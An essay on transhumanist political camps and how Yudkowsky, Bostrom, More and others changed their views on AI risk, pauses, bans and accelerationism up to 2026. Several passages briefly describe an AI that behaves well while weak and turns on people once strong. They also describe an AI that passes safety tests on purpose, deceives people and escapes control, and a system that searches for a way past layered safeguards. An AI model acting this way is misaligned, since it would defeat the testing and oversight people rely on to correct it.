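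The poll is only a rough guide. People chose whether to answer, and the recent quarrel may have made committed libertarians more eager to respond. Hughes did not report how many took part. Anyone could also join the list, so its subscribers did not necessarily agree with the Extropy Institute.

Members of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) were more mixed. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, published the association's 2003 and 2005 member surveys to answer critics who called it socialist. Libertarians of various kinds made up 23 percent in 2003 and 22 percent in 2005. Socialists rose from 14 to 17 percent, while progressives, including Greens and social democrats, stayed at 21 percent, so the left as a whole rose from 35 to 38 percent. Many of the others were moderate or apolitical, or hoped for some future political system.

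The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the WTA surveys counted left-wing anarchists and libertarian socialists as socialists. Counting both groups as libertarians raises the libertarian share to 32 percent in both years, still far below the 56 percent on the Extropians' list. The association's membership was also more international. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, wrote that about 45 percent of the more than 1,100 members who answered surveys in 2004 and 2005 lived in the United States.

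A third survey, released in January 2008, bears on the claim about the rapture. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds 2008) reported that almost a third of respondents expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds was alarmed that so many people would promote technologies they expected to end badly, although some respondents may have taken "cataclysmic" to mean only sudden and enormous. The result also counts against Hughes's 2002 claim that most transhumanists held apocalyptic expectations. Many Extropians may have held them, but most members of his own association apparently did not.

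Enthusiasm for the Singularity also extended beyond libertarians. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, discussed a survey of readers of his think tank, the IEET. About 60 percent of the technoprogressives and 58 percent of the radical leftists supported "singularitarianism" to some extent, compared with 45 percent of everybody else. These readers had chosen to follow a left-leaning transhumanist website, so they cannot represent the left in general, but their answers show that people could want democratic control of technology and also expect a Singularity.

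### Shared organisations and different answers

Some Extropians suspected that Hughes wanted to use the WTA to promote left-wing politics. Hughes replied that he had written the essay before joining, and that he hoped the Extropy Institute would become an affiliate, which it did by March. Bostrom chaired the association while Hughes served as its secretary, and Bostrom later co-founded the IEET. By 2006 More and Vita-More were honorary vice-chairs of the WTA, and Hughes, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, was its executive director.

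They could work together partly because they agreed about personal enhancement. On 9 January a list member pointed out that the association's Declaration, though officially neutral, said people have a "moral right" to extend their abilities. The writer argued that if interfering with peaceful self-improvement is immoral, a majority may not forbid it, and that this is the libertarian position. This was a good observation, but Hughes could accept the right without being a libertarian, since he could still want taxpayers to fund enhancement for people who couldn't afford it.

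The agreement ended where a technology could kill people who had not chosen to use it. In *Anders response to "Politics of Transhumanism"* (Hughes, 2002), Hughes replied to Anders Sandberg, who favoured a world of many different societies that people were free to leave. Hughes asked whether transhumanists should then tolerate an island state that was experimenting with nanotechnological weapons of mass destruction. He thought such dangers showed the need for "global governance and collective security". Jacques Du Pasquier, a French list member who did not call himself a libertarian, instead quoted with approval a passage from the Extropian principles that rejected "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts". He thought respect for everyone's freedom was the best guarantee against a nightmarish future. Such respect would not stop the island state, but a global authority strong enough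 to stop it might misuse its power.

The table compares the camps' answers, mainly from what More, Hughes, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote between 2000 and 2007.

| Question | Extropians | Democratic transhumanists | Risk-focused transhumanists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a ban work? | No. It would disarm responsible people, though developers might give up some dangerous methods voluntarily. | Not for a whole technology with valuable peaceful uses. Governments can restrict particular uses. | Not for whole fields. Bostrom accepted strict temporary controls on the most dangerous devices. |
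| How likely is catastrophe? | Possible. More gave no figure. | Likely enough to need a serious response. Hughes gave no overall figure. | Bostrom: at least 25 percent. Yudkowsky: very likely if nanotechnology comes before AI. |
| What should the state do? | Protect an open society and avoid coercion. | Regulate for safety, pay for fair access and support international inspections. | Yudkowsky: leave AI projects to informal pressure. Bostrom: regulate internationally, with surveillance and, if necessary, force. |
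| What does delay cost? | Lives lost to disease and ageing, and weaker defences. | Lost cures and defences. But regulation that slows innovation at first may help it later by reassuring the public. | Yudkowsky: careless groups find AI easier to build. Bostrom: people spend longer exposed to other dangers. |
| Which technology should come first? | No fixed order. People should merge with machines as both improve. | Defences and human enhancement, before superintelligent machines. | Yudkowsky: Friendly AI. Bostrom: protective technologies, including superintelligence. |

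The risk-focused camp agreed about what to fear and mostly agreed about the best order for developing the technologies, but they disagreed about government. Yudkowsky shared the libertarians' distrust of regulation, while Bostrom's international controls resembled those Hughes proposed. Leitl feared extinction as much as Yudkowsky or Bostrom did, and wanted AI to come late. Someone's level of worry about extinction therefore did not reliably predict whether they trusted the state, or even which technology they wanted first.

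### How historians divide the movement

In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier trace transhumanism from British socialists of the 1920s to the liberals who came to dominate it after the Second World War. They divide recent liberal transhumanism into two branches, mainly by attitudes to the state. Extropians rejected state sovereignty, and some hoped to escape it in cyberspace, on the high seas or in space. Bostrom and others wanted global control of technology through a mixture of state and market regulation.

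This division puts Bostrom and Hughes together, which fits their views on government better than the three-camp scheme does. It leaves Yudkowsky without an obvious place, since he shared Bostrom's fears but not his policies. It also overstates how extreme More was when he answered Joy. Bell and Taillandier write of his "unconditional rejection of the state", relying largely on articles from the early 1990s. But More had dropped "Spontaneous Order" from his principles by 1998, and by 2002 he was willing to accept some non-libertarian societies.

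Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, sorts transhumanist futures by what is supposed to bring them about: the unlimited liberty of individuals to use technology on themselves, the market's ability to organise knowledge, or the rational adding up of everyone's interests over the long term. More drew on both individual liberty and the market, while Bostrom's concern for future generations fits the long-term calculation. Hughes fits none of these well, because he relied on elections, public agencies and political campaigns. A related essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, comes closer to the three camps. It distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions, and includes the effort to protect intelligence and civilisation from existential risk.

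Thomas calls transhumanism "a distinctly schismatic discourse" and thinks More cannot impose his version on it, because more influential figures such as Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict some of his central beliefs. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, is more suspicious of the risk-focused branch. In a working paper on the effective altruism movement, Gleiberman describes a strategy of turning transhumanist optimism into a concern with safety while still promoting the same technologies. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did both fear AI and want it built. But they expressed their fear of extinction in emails to a few fellow enthusiasts in 1997, when they had little to gain from it, so the fear probably did not begin as a strategy.

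Bell and Taillandier also argue that both socialist and liberal transhumanists gave scientific or economic elites a vital role in choosing humanity's future. Yudkowsky is a clear example, since he was willing to trust whoever built the first AI. Hughes fits less well because he wanted voters to have the final say, though he also wanted regulators to have some independence.

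## How did the authors of these arguments judge AI later?

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted careful programmers to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived, but he now wants governments to stop anyone from building one. Nick Bostrom grew more cautious for about a decade and then, in 2026, published an argument for building superintelligence fairly soon. Max More's position has changed least. When he and Yudkowsky debated AI online in January 2026, Yudkowsky defended a worldwide ban, and More objected that only an authoritarian world regime could enforce it, much as he had objected to Joy's call for relinquishment.

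### Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002

Yudkowsky first came to believe that Friendly AI was far harder to build than he had thought. About 20 years later, he concluded that governments should use force to keep people from building any other kind of AI.

Yudkowsky (2008) described the first step, which he dated to late 2002, in a blog post titled *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that for six years he had carefully avoided revising his plans, and that he now had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." He had understood that a person can show that a course of action is the best one available and still be killed by taking it. In 2000 he had told Eugene Leitl that the best available course was to trust the engineer who built the first AI. That might still have been true in 2002, but it gave nobody a reason to expect the engineer to succeed.

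He also considered alternatives to AI. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted under the post, he said he wanted research organisations to try enhancing human intelligence, and offered them his ideas if somebody would pay at least $100 million a year. Nobody was paying, and computers kept getting faster, so he stayed with AI. Learning that the problem was harder made him more careful about his own work, but he trusted governments no more than before. He went on opposing regulation, and issued his challenge to Bill Hibbard the following spring.

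Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, pointed out the weakness in this position in a reply to the 2008 post. He argued that researchers who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AI. Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so it was unlikely to finish first or to affect the future. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was not a separate part that programmers could add: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He complained that other AI researchers wanted to press on without understanding even the basic problems he had already worked out, and that they justified this by saying somebody else would otherwise take the prize.

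Legg was right about the race. Large companies built the powerful systems of the 2020s without waiting for a theory of Friendliness. Another reader concluded "then we're all doomed," because if a careful group can't win, the first superintelligence will come from a less careful one.

In 2008 Yudkowsky still hoped that a small group could succeed. His chapter that year, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everyone, so a single defector can ruin them. Others need a majority, such as enough voters to pass a law, and can work if there are decades available. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to finish a particular task. Yudkowsky considered strategies that need everyone unworkable and preferred local ones. A ban on AI seemed unworkable for the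 same reason, since one laboratory that ignored it could build a dangerous AI.

### From a small team to a worldwide halt

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. Reason (2023) objected that the letter demanded nearly perfect foresight, because it would allow powerful AI only once people were confident of its effects. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an article for *Time*, he pointed out that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and said that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. By safe he meant only that the AI would not kill "literally everyone", not that it would be perfectly safe. He argued that researchers could not learn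 from this failure as they usually do from others, because nobody would survive to try again.

The article called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. It argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop such training. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) countered that dystopian thinking about AI needed a pause most.

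Yudkowsky expanded the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They proposed that nations enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded to speed up AI development, now says survival depends on delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary".

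Yudkowsky objected in 2001 that better computers would eventually let a lone hacker build an AI. He evidently still believes this, so he wants the ban to restrict computers too. He also wants it to cover algorithms, and so accepts Joy's view that limits must apply to knowledge as well as machines.

### Which of the 2001 premises survived?

In his old plan, Yudkowsky assumed that Friendliness would add little to the work of building an AI. An estimate of 30 years or more for the safety research contradicts that assumption. If safety takes decades and capability takes a few years, a project that skips the safety work will nearly always finish first.

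He also stopped hoping that the most capable AI builders would be the safest. That hope depended on people needing to understand minds to make one. Developers instead trained large networks whose workings they could not understand, so a company could lead the field without knowing what goals its system had. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he called AI companies' safety work a "complete clown show" in the 2026 debate and said he would not trust the people now in charge even if their systems were transparent.

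Yudkowsky's most striking change was on coercion. In 2000 he told Leitl that force would only make the situation worse, but he now proposes bombing data centres. The cases differ because Leitl was speaking of his own willingness to attack laboratories, whereas Yudkowsky wants states to enforce a public treaty. Even so, somebody would have to decide that a particular data centre violated the treaty, and a mistake could start a war.

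Yudkowsky did not need to change how he compared risks. If building superintelligence without a ban carries a 95 percent risk of killing everyone, a failed ban can add at most 5 percentage points. If a successful ban removed the whole risk, it would be worth attempting whenever its chance of success was above 5 percent, even if failure meant certain death. With the figures he had used against Joy in 2001, a ban needed a two-in-three chance of success. Most of the difference between his earlier and later positions therefore comes from his estimate of the chance that the first superintelligence is fatal, and the comparison is only as reliable as the evidence for that estimate.

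Yudkowsky did not stop wanting superintelligence. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, with help from genetically engineered geniuses. In the 2026 debate Yudkowsky was also receptive to uploads, and imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" ones modifying one of their number, checking the result and gradually becoming smarter. He argued that people start out friendly and that others can tell whether they remain so when made smarter, but can't tell this about an AI that has merely learned to say the right things. This is close to the order of development Leitl had wanted in 2000. Leitl worried that the first uploads might abandon everyone else, and their paranoia about one another might reduce that danger but would not remove it.

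### Bostrom's patient on the operating table

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people should build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) emphasized care much more. It explained how an AI could behave well while weak and turn on people once strong, and it ended by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular point of view. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the book "notably precautionary" and his next major statement on the subject "a striking evolution in his thinking".

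In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Critics had compared it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom objected that a healthy person who declines to play roulette goes on living, while about 170,000 people already die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replied that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Max More had made much the same argument against Bill Joy in 2000.

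Bostrom began with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumed that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

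(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer, so Bostrom added a second model. Each year of waiting reduces the risk of the launch, but some people die before it happens. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. His equations imply that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

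(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, people should wait about nine years and launch when the risk is about 19 percent. If the work halves the risk every year, they should wait just under four years and launch at about 3 percent. If it cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, waiting achieves so little that they should launch immediately, with the risk still at 50 percent. Bostrom tried versions in which people value distant years less, dislike gambling with their lives or expect a much better life afterwards. The best delay changed but usually remained short.

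The reasoning so far counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom's maxipok rule of 2002, which put avoiding existential disaster first, gives a very different answer. If the risk from AI starts at the same 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of existential disaster, the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival is about 38 years away. By then the risk from AI is below 1 percent. At the present death rate, about 1.8 billion more people would die during the extra 28 years or so. Someone who counts every later generation would accept that delay, but someone who cares only about the living would not.

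In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he had meant to analyse the question from the perspective of future generations too, but had set that aside for work that "might never get done". A reply in the discussion of the paper defended studying the interests of existing people separately, as one component of a more complicated ethics. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that the 97 percent threshold is not Bostrom's estimate of how much risk humanity should accept, all things considered.

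The threshold is hard to accept even for people who care only about the living. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also represent the share of the population killed by the launch. In the model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore as acceptable as a certainty that 97 percent die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Few people would let anyone else accept the second option for them.

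### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advised moving quickly to the point where superintelligence could be built, then being ready to pause before using it fully. He expected safety research to progress fastest just after that point, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasted from a few months to a few years.

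Yudkowsky rejects the premise. He told the 2026 debate that research into the inner workings of such a system would be like playing a clever game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, when the alien is smarter than you and getting smarter. Bostrom's model of safety tests leaves out a related problem that he had warned about in his 2014 book, that a dangerous AI might behave well on purpose until it no longer had to. In the model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe still passes each test 80 percent of the time, so a single pass proves little. The tests are useful mainly because a very dangerous system would fail them repeatedly, but an AI that was behaving well on purpose might pass every one.

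Bostrom also listed more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, many of them familiar from the replies to Joy. Work might move underground or to less scrupulous developers. Computers and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. Enforcement might require a totalitarian apparatus, and a temporary halt might become what he called, using Joy's word, "permanent relinquishment". He thought a pause would be least risky if a single leading developer chose to use its lead to take precautions, since the pause would end when a rival caught up. But he observed that today's leader is only a few months ahead. For a longer pause, he suggested that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

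Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summed up Bostrom's argument in his newsletter *Import AI 445* as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called it accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label partly fits, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best launch date was earlier than the one the world would reach by default. But Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he asks for a pause at the most profitable moment, which few accelerationists do.

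Bostrom's model also suggests a way to reduce the conflict. If doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die waiting for safer AI. In his example, age-related decline falls by 90 percent within five years, and people could then wait 50 years with a smaller risk of death than they now face in ten. He thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely soon, but More and Yudkowsky could both support research on ageing.

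### More's existential opportunity

More answered the 2023 calls for a pause in AI development with an essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. The futurist David Wood, another transhumanist, criticised it that June in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023). He thought More had reduced the choice to stopping AI or hurrying to enjoy it, and had left out responsible development.

More replied under Wood's article that he was not asking for the benefits "as quickly as possible without any safety measures", and that several of his proposals would slow AI compared with doing nothing. He wanted courts to hold the creators and users of AI responsible under existing liability law, along with product recalls, contracts and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI because he expected companies to capture it and officials to block useful work, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission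 as an example. This was more specific than his call in 2000 for preventive measures against runaway AI, which didn't say who should take them. But as James Hughes had pointed out in 2002, liability can't deal with extinction, so More's approach suits a faulty medical program much better than a superintelligence.

They also argued about how to estimate the danger. More's essay quoted a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, among them that the AI has real intelligence, acts as an agent, improves itself, deceives people and escapes control. Multiplying eight probabilities can give a small number. If each is 50 percent, the result is 0.4 percent, but if each is 90 percent, it is 43 percent. The conditions are also not independent, since an AI that can improve itself and deceive people is probably also hard to control. Hal Finney had used a similar list against Leitl. Wood objected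 that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, so people should add the risks. Four independent dangers of 10 percent each give a 34 percent chance that at least one occurs.

More had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities, and he conceded that adding them made sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought a list of obstacles was mostly appropriate for the scenario in which one AI kills everyone.

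More returned to the subject in 2025 with a series of essays, beginning with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*. He doubts that human-level AI would turn into superintelligence almost at once, and expects economic, organisational and psychological obstacles to slow the change. As early as 2002, he had predicted a surge rather than a sudden break. If he is right, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, which makes his preference for trial and error much safer.

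### Hughes and Joy

Hughes's view of a pause is less clear. In a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, available on the IEET's website, he said he wanted to build a bridge to mainstream public policy so that technoprogressives could "come in from the cold, from the futurist fringes". He proposed licensing dangerous AI and perhaps outlawing some kinds, which went well beyond what most of his audience wanted at the time. Yudkowsky has since called for stricter restrictions than Hughes proposed then.

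It is also unclear whether Joy still favours relinquishment. Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE* carries the abstract of his talk looking back over computing from 1975 to 2025, in which he promised some thoughts on managing technology and on "the future of scientific and AI computing". The notice says that Joy, who wrote the *Wired* essay, is an investor in and unpaid adviser to the venture Nodra.AI. His involvement need not mean he has changed his mind, because in 2000 he asked for limits only on certain technologies.

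### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Vita-More met at an online event held by Humanity+ (called the World Transhumanist Association until 2008). All four had argued on the Extropians' list in the 1990s. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the event as an enjoyable revival of the old discussions. Its writer belongs to what he calls the "hardline pro-AI camp".

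Yudkowsky based his case on methods, arguing that anyone who builds a superintelligence as a black box, a system whose workings its makers can't inspect, will get one that does not care about people, whether or not it resembles today's language models. It could kill people without hating them if it had another use for their atoms. More asked why many AIs with different origins and training should all turn against humanity, and why they would not settle for good enough or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, would treat you just as an AI with one such goal would. He compared this to Bill Gates, who wants many different things but will not give you a billion dollars.

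This reply shows that complicated goals are not enough to make an AI kind, but More was also asking why none of the goals would be friendly. Yudkowsky's answer depends on the claim that training can't reliably give an AI friendly goals, and More found his scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof. More's claim that language models were reaching their limits and had done nothing truly novel was weaker. The next month, Clark's newsletter reported that AI systems were solving frontier mathematics proofs.

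Sandberg took a position between them. He thought people could never prove a messy system safe, but that several imperfect safeguards might together be good enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. If each of five safeguards independently misses 20 percent of dangerous failures, only about one failure in 3,000 gets past them all. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail. With those numbers, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of a thousand dangerous failures gets through. The safeguards would also stop failing independently if an intelligent system searched for a way past them. He considered malicious people using AI a more concrete danger in the near term than superintelligence.

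Vita-More preferred merging with AI to fearing it, as she and More had in 2000. She also proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the preferences that machines express instead of demanding obedience. This could help with AIs that want something people can offer, but it gives no protection against an AI strong enough to take what it wants, the case that worried Yudkowsky.

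When Vita-More asked how he would deal with countries that broke an agreement, Yudkowsky described the United States and China banning AI together and bombing North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons if North Korea defected. He would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it meant a conventional war. This scenario gets round his own 2008 objection that a ban needs everyone's consent, because two powerful states could impose one if they were frightened enough. Bostrom had proposed roughly the same approach for nanotechnological assemblers in 2002.

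Sandberg did not consider the idea far-fetched, because dull, technical treaties do shape what countries do. He thought detection was a bigger obstacle. Enriching uranium takes enormous plants, whereas AI is becoming more efficient and needs less equipment, so inspectors would have to find more sites, and smaller ones. Max More thought that the control needed to prevent AI everywhere would itself threaten human freedom, and that the calculation should also include people dying of old age.

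Yudkowsky said near the end that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That is true of much of the evening's disagreement, since More would presumably support a ban if he believed that the first superintelligence would kill everyone. It is less true of people who put the risk somewhere in the middle. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's method is nine years if the goal is to benefit people now living, or 38 if the goal is humanity's survival. Better predictions about AI would not help them choose between those goals.

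## Did this split foreshadow the divide between accelerationists and the AI safety field?

Most of the arguments that now divide accelerationists from the AI safety field already appear in the replies to Joy, but only the safety field clearly descends from the people who wrote those replies. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other members of the Extropians' email list helped found the safety field. The accelerationists of the 2020s repeated much of Max More's case but mostly credited other people. Today's sides also don't match the camps of 2000 very well. Leading AI companies adopted the old plan to build a safe AI first, while Yudkowsky, who had proposed it, came to want a ban.

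A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and has funded much AI safety research.

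The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a wider audience in October 2023, seven months after the open letter asking for a six-month pause. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) put Beff Jezos at the top of a list of "patron saints".

### More's case, 23 years later

Andreessen comes closest to More when he argues that delaying technology causes deaths. More had called ageing a "serial extinction" and accused people who held technology back of complicity in death. Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". His examples were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, whereas More cared most about ageing.

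This argument includes only the deaths that waiting would cause. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a million deaths a year, a reduction of about 0.013 points would be enough. Andreessen offered no estimate of that risk.

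More and Andreessen also warned that restraint would help the wrong people. More worried about hidden groups as well as governments, whereas Andreessen was thinking of countries, and wrote that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". This argument is a reason for the United States not to stop alone, but a poor reason to reject a treaty that would also bind China. It also assumes that whoever builds the most advanced AI can control it, which the safety field doubts.

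More's claim that a ban would fail has no real counterpart in the manifesto. Andreessen mostly argued that slowing technology is wrong and did not discuss whether anyone could do it. He based his case against government control on Hayek's argument that planners cannot know enough.

Verdon, writing as beff, gave a more technical version in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He argued that regulators rely on models too simple to predict how a complicated society will respond. He also argued that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. He thought even total surveillance would not help, because officials could act only on explanations a human can follow. Verdon's arguments resemble More's 1991 article on spontaneous order much more than More's reply to Joy, which no longer argued from markets. Like the 1991 article, they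 are much weaker against a ban on one dangerous design than against a planned economy.

Max More conceded far more to his opponents than Andreessen did, and ended his essay by advising humanity to "check our flight equipment" before takeoff. Andreessen listed "existential risk", "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The e/acc co-founders Verdon and the pseudonymous Bayeslord were less dismissive. The New Atlantis reported that both repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and Bayeslord called such "reliability engineering" valuable.

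### What e/acc took from physics

Unlike More, Verdon based his case for faster progress on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. He drew on physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation", in which matter that receives energy from outside can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and release it as heat. Verdon argued that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. In his view, life does this well, intelligence helps life do it better, and capitalism directs resources to the companies and states that do it best. He concluded that people should help this process and called doing so following the "will of the universe".

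The word "exponentially" comes from a real result. In its simplest form, the result states that

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = *e*^(Δ*S*/*k*)

where Δ*S* is the entropy the process produces and *k* is a constant of physics. The equation explains why a broken egg never reassembles itself. But it compares a process with the same process run backwards, not one possible future with another, so it does not show that a large civilisation is more likely than a small one or none at all. A nuclear war would also turn a great deal of usable energy into entropy.

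Even if physics did favour growth, that would not make growth good. One reader commented on Verdon's notes with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. It is also unclear why an inevitable process needs a movement to support it. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon answered that pessimism and optimism both help bring about what they predict. That is plausible for investment, since people build more when they expect to succeed, but being confident in a machine does not make it safe.

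Verdon had another scientific argument, based on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In Verdon's version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. He reasoned that regulation slows companies' improvement by making them more alike. The rule works because fitter variants replace less fit ones. This is usually tolerable among companies, because when one goes bankrupt its rivals carry on. But an AI accident that killed everyone would leave no rivals to adapt. If each of ten companies independently ran a 1 percent risk of such an accident, the chance of at least one would be almost 10 percent.

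### Would accelerationists mind being replaced?

Max More wanted people to absorb their machines, and rejected Moravec's forecast that machines would leave people behind. Verdon wrote that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he expected intelligence to take non-biological forms as it spread to the stars. In a post that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes, he told other AI developers that his side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Some Extropians held a similar view, regarding AIs as humanity's children. But Verdon exaggerated the contrast with transhumanism, since many transhumanists hoped to become uploads, which would not be biological either.

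It would be unfair to say that Verdon welcomes human extinction. A defender, in *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, called that charge "horrifically disingenuous". According to this writer, Verdon does not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. That explains why he would dislike such a world, but not why it is unlikely. The same writer gives a better account of the dispute as a disagreement over whether markets will make AI serve people. In his notes, Verdon also promises that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out to conscious ones, but he offers no evidence that consciousness helps a machine compete.

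Andreessen is closer to More than to Verdon on this subject. He wrote that the machines work for us, called people "the ultimate resource", and hoped for a human population of 50 billion or more.

### From the Extropians' list to the safety field

The safety field's descent from the Extropians is well documented. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Anders Sandberg joined him there. The next year Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who had argued about AI on the list in 2000, started the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In 2009 it led to LessWrong, a forum where many future safety researchers first encountered the subject. The New Atlantis dates the Singularity Institute's work on AI risk to 2005, but the institute had already published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

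The institute also helped the companies that would build powerful AI. The journalist Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021) how Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis used its 2010 Singularity Summit to meet the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. Thiel soon put money into their new company, DeepMind. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but Thiel's investment in DeepMind supports his claim. The institute told rich and clever people how powerful AI would be, and this attracted some who wanted to build it.

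Not everyone in the AI safety field came to it through transhumanism. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who signed the 2023 letter, came to the issue from university research. His reasons for worrying would need an answer even if the Extropians had been wrong.

### Did e/acc come from the Extropians?

Accelerationists have no comparable line of people and organisations leading back to More. In his notes, Verdon instead credits the philosopher Nick Land with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In the 1990s, Land belonged to a group in Coventry, England, that coined "hyperstition" for ideas that make themselves real, and Verdon used the same word to explain the danger of pessimism. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration calls Land's accelerationism the much darker "British cousin" of Extropianism, a comparison that implies resemblance but not that one descended from the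 other.

Some older accelerationists did not want e/acc counted as part of their movement. When the investor Garry Tan insisted that e/acc was nonpartisan and had technological optimism at its core, Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) responded with amusement that he had confirmed it was only "a centrist accelerationism".

Verdon told Fridman that he started the movement because pessimism about the future was spreading online in late 2021 and early 2022. In a conversation with Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled having a "posthumanist/transhumanist bent" and bonding with the other founders over their attacks on effective altruists and AI safety. His company's name, Extropic, may also reflect transhumanist influence, but a physicist who works on entropy could have chosen it without having read More.

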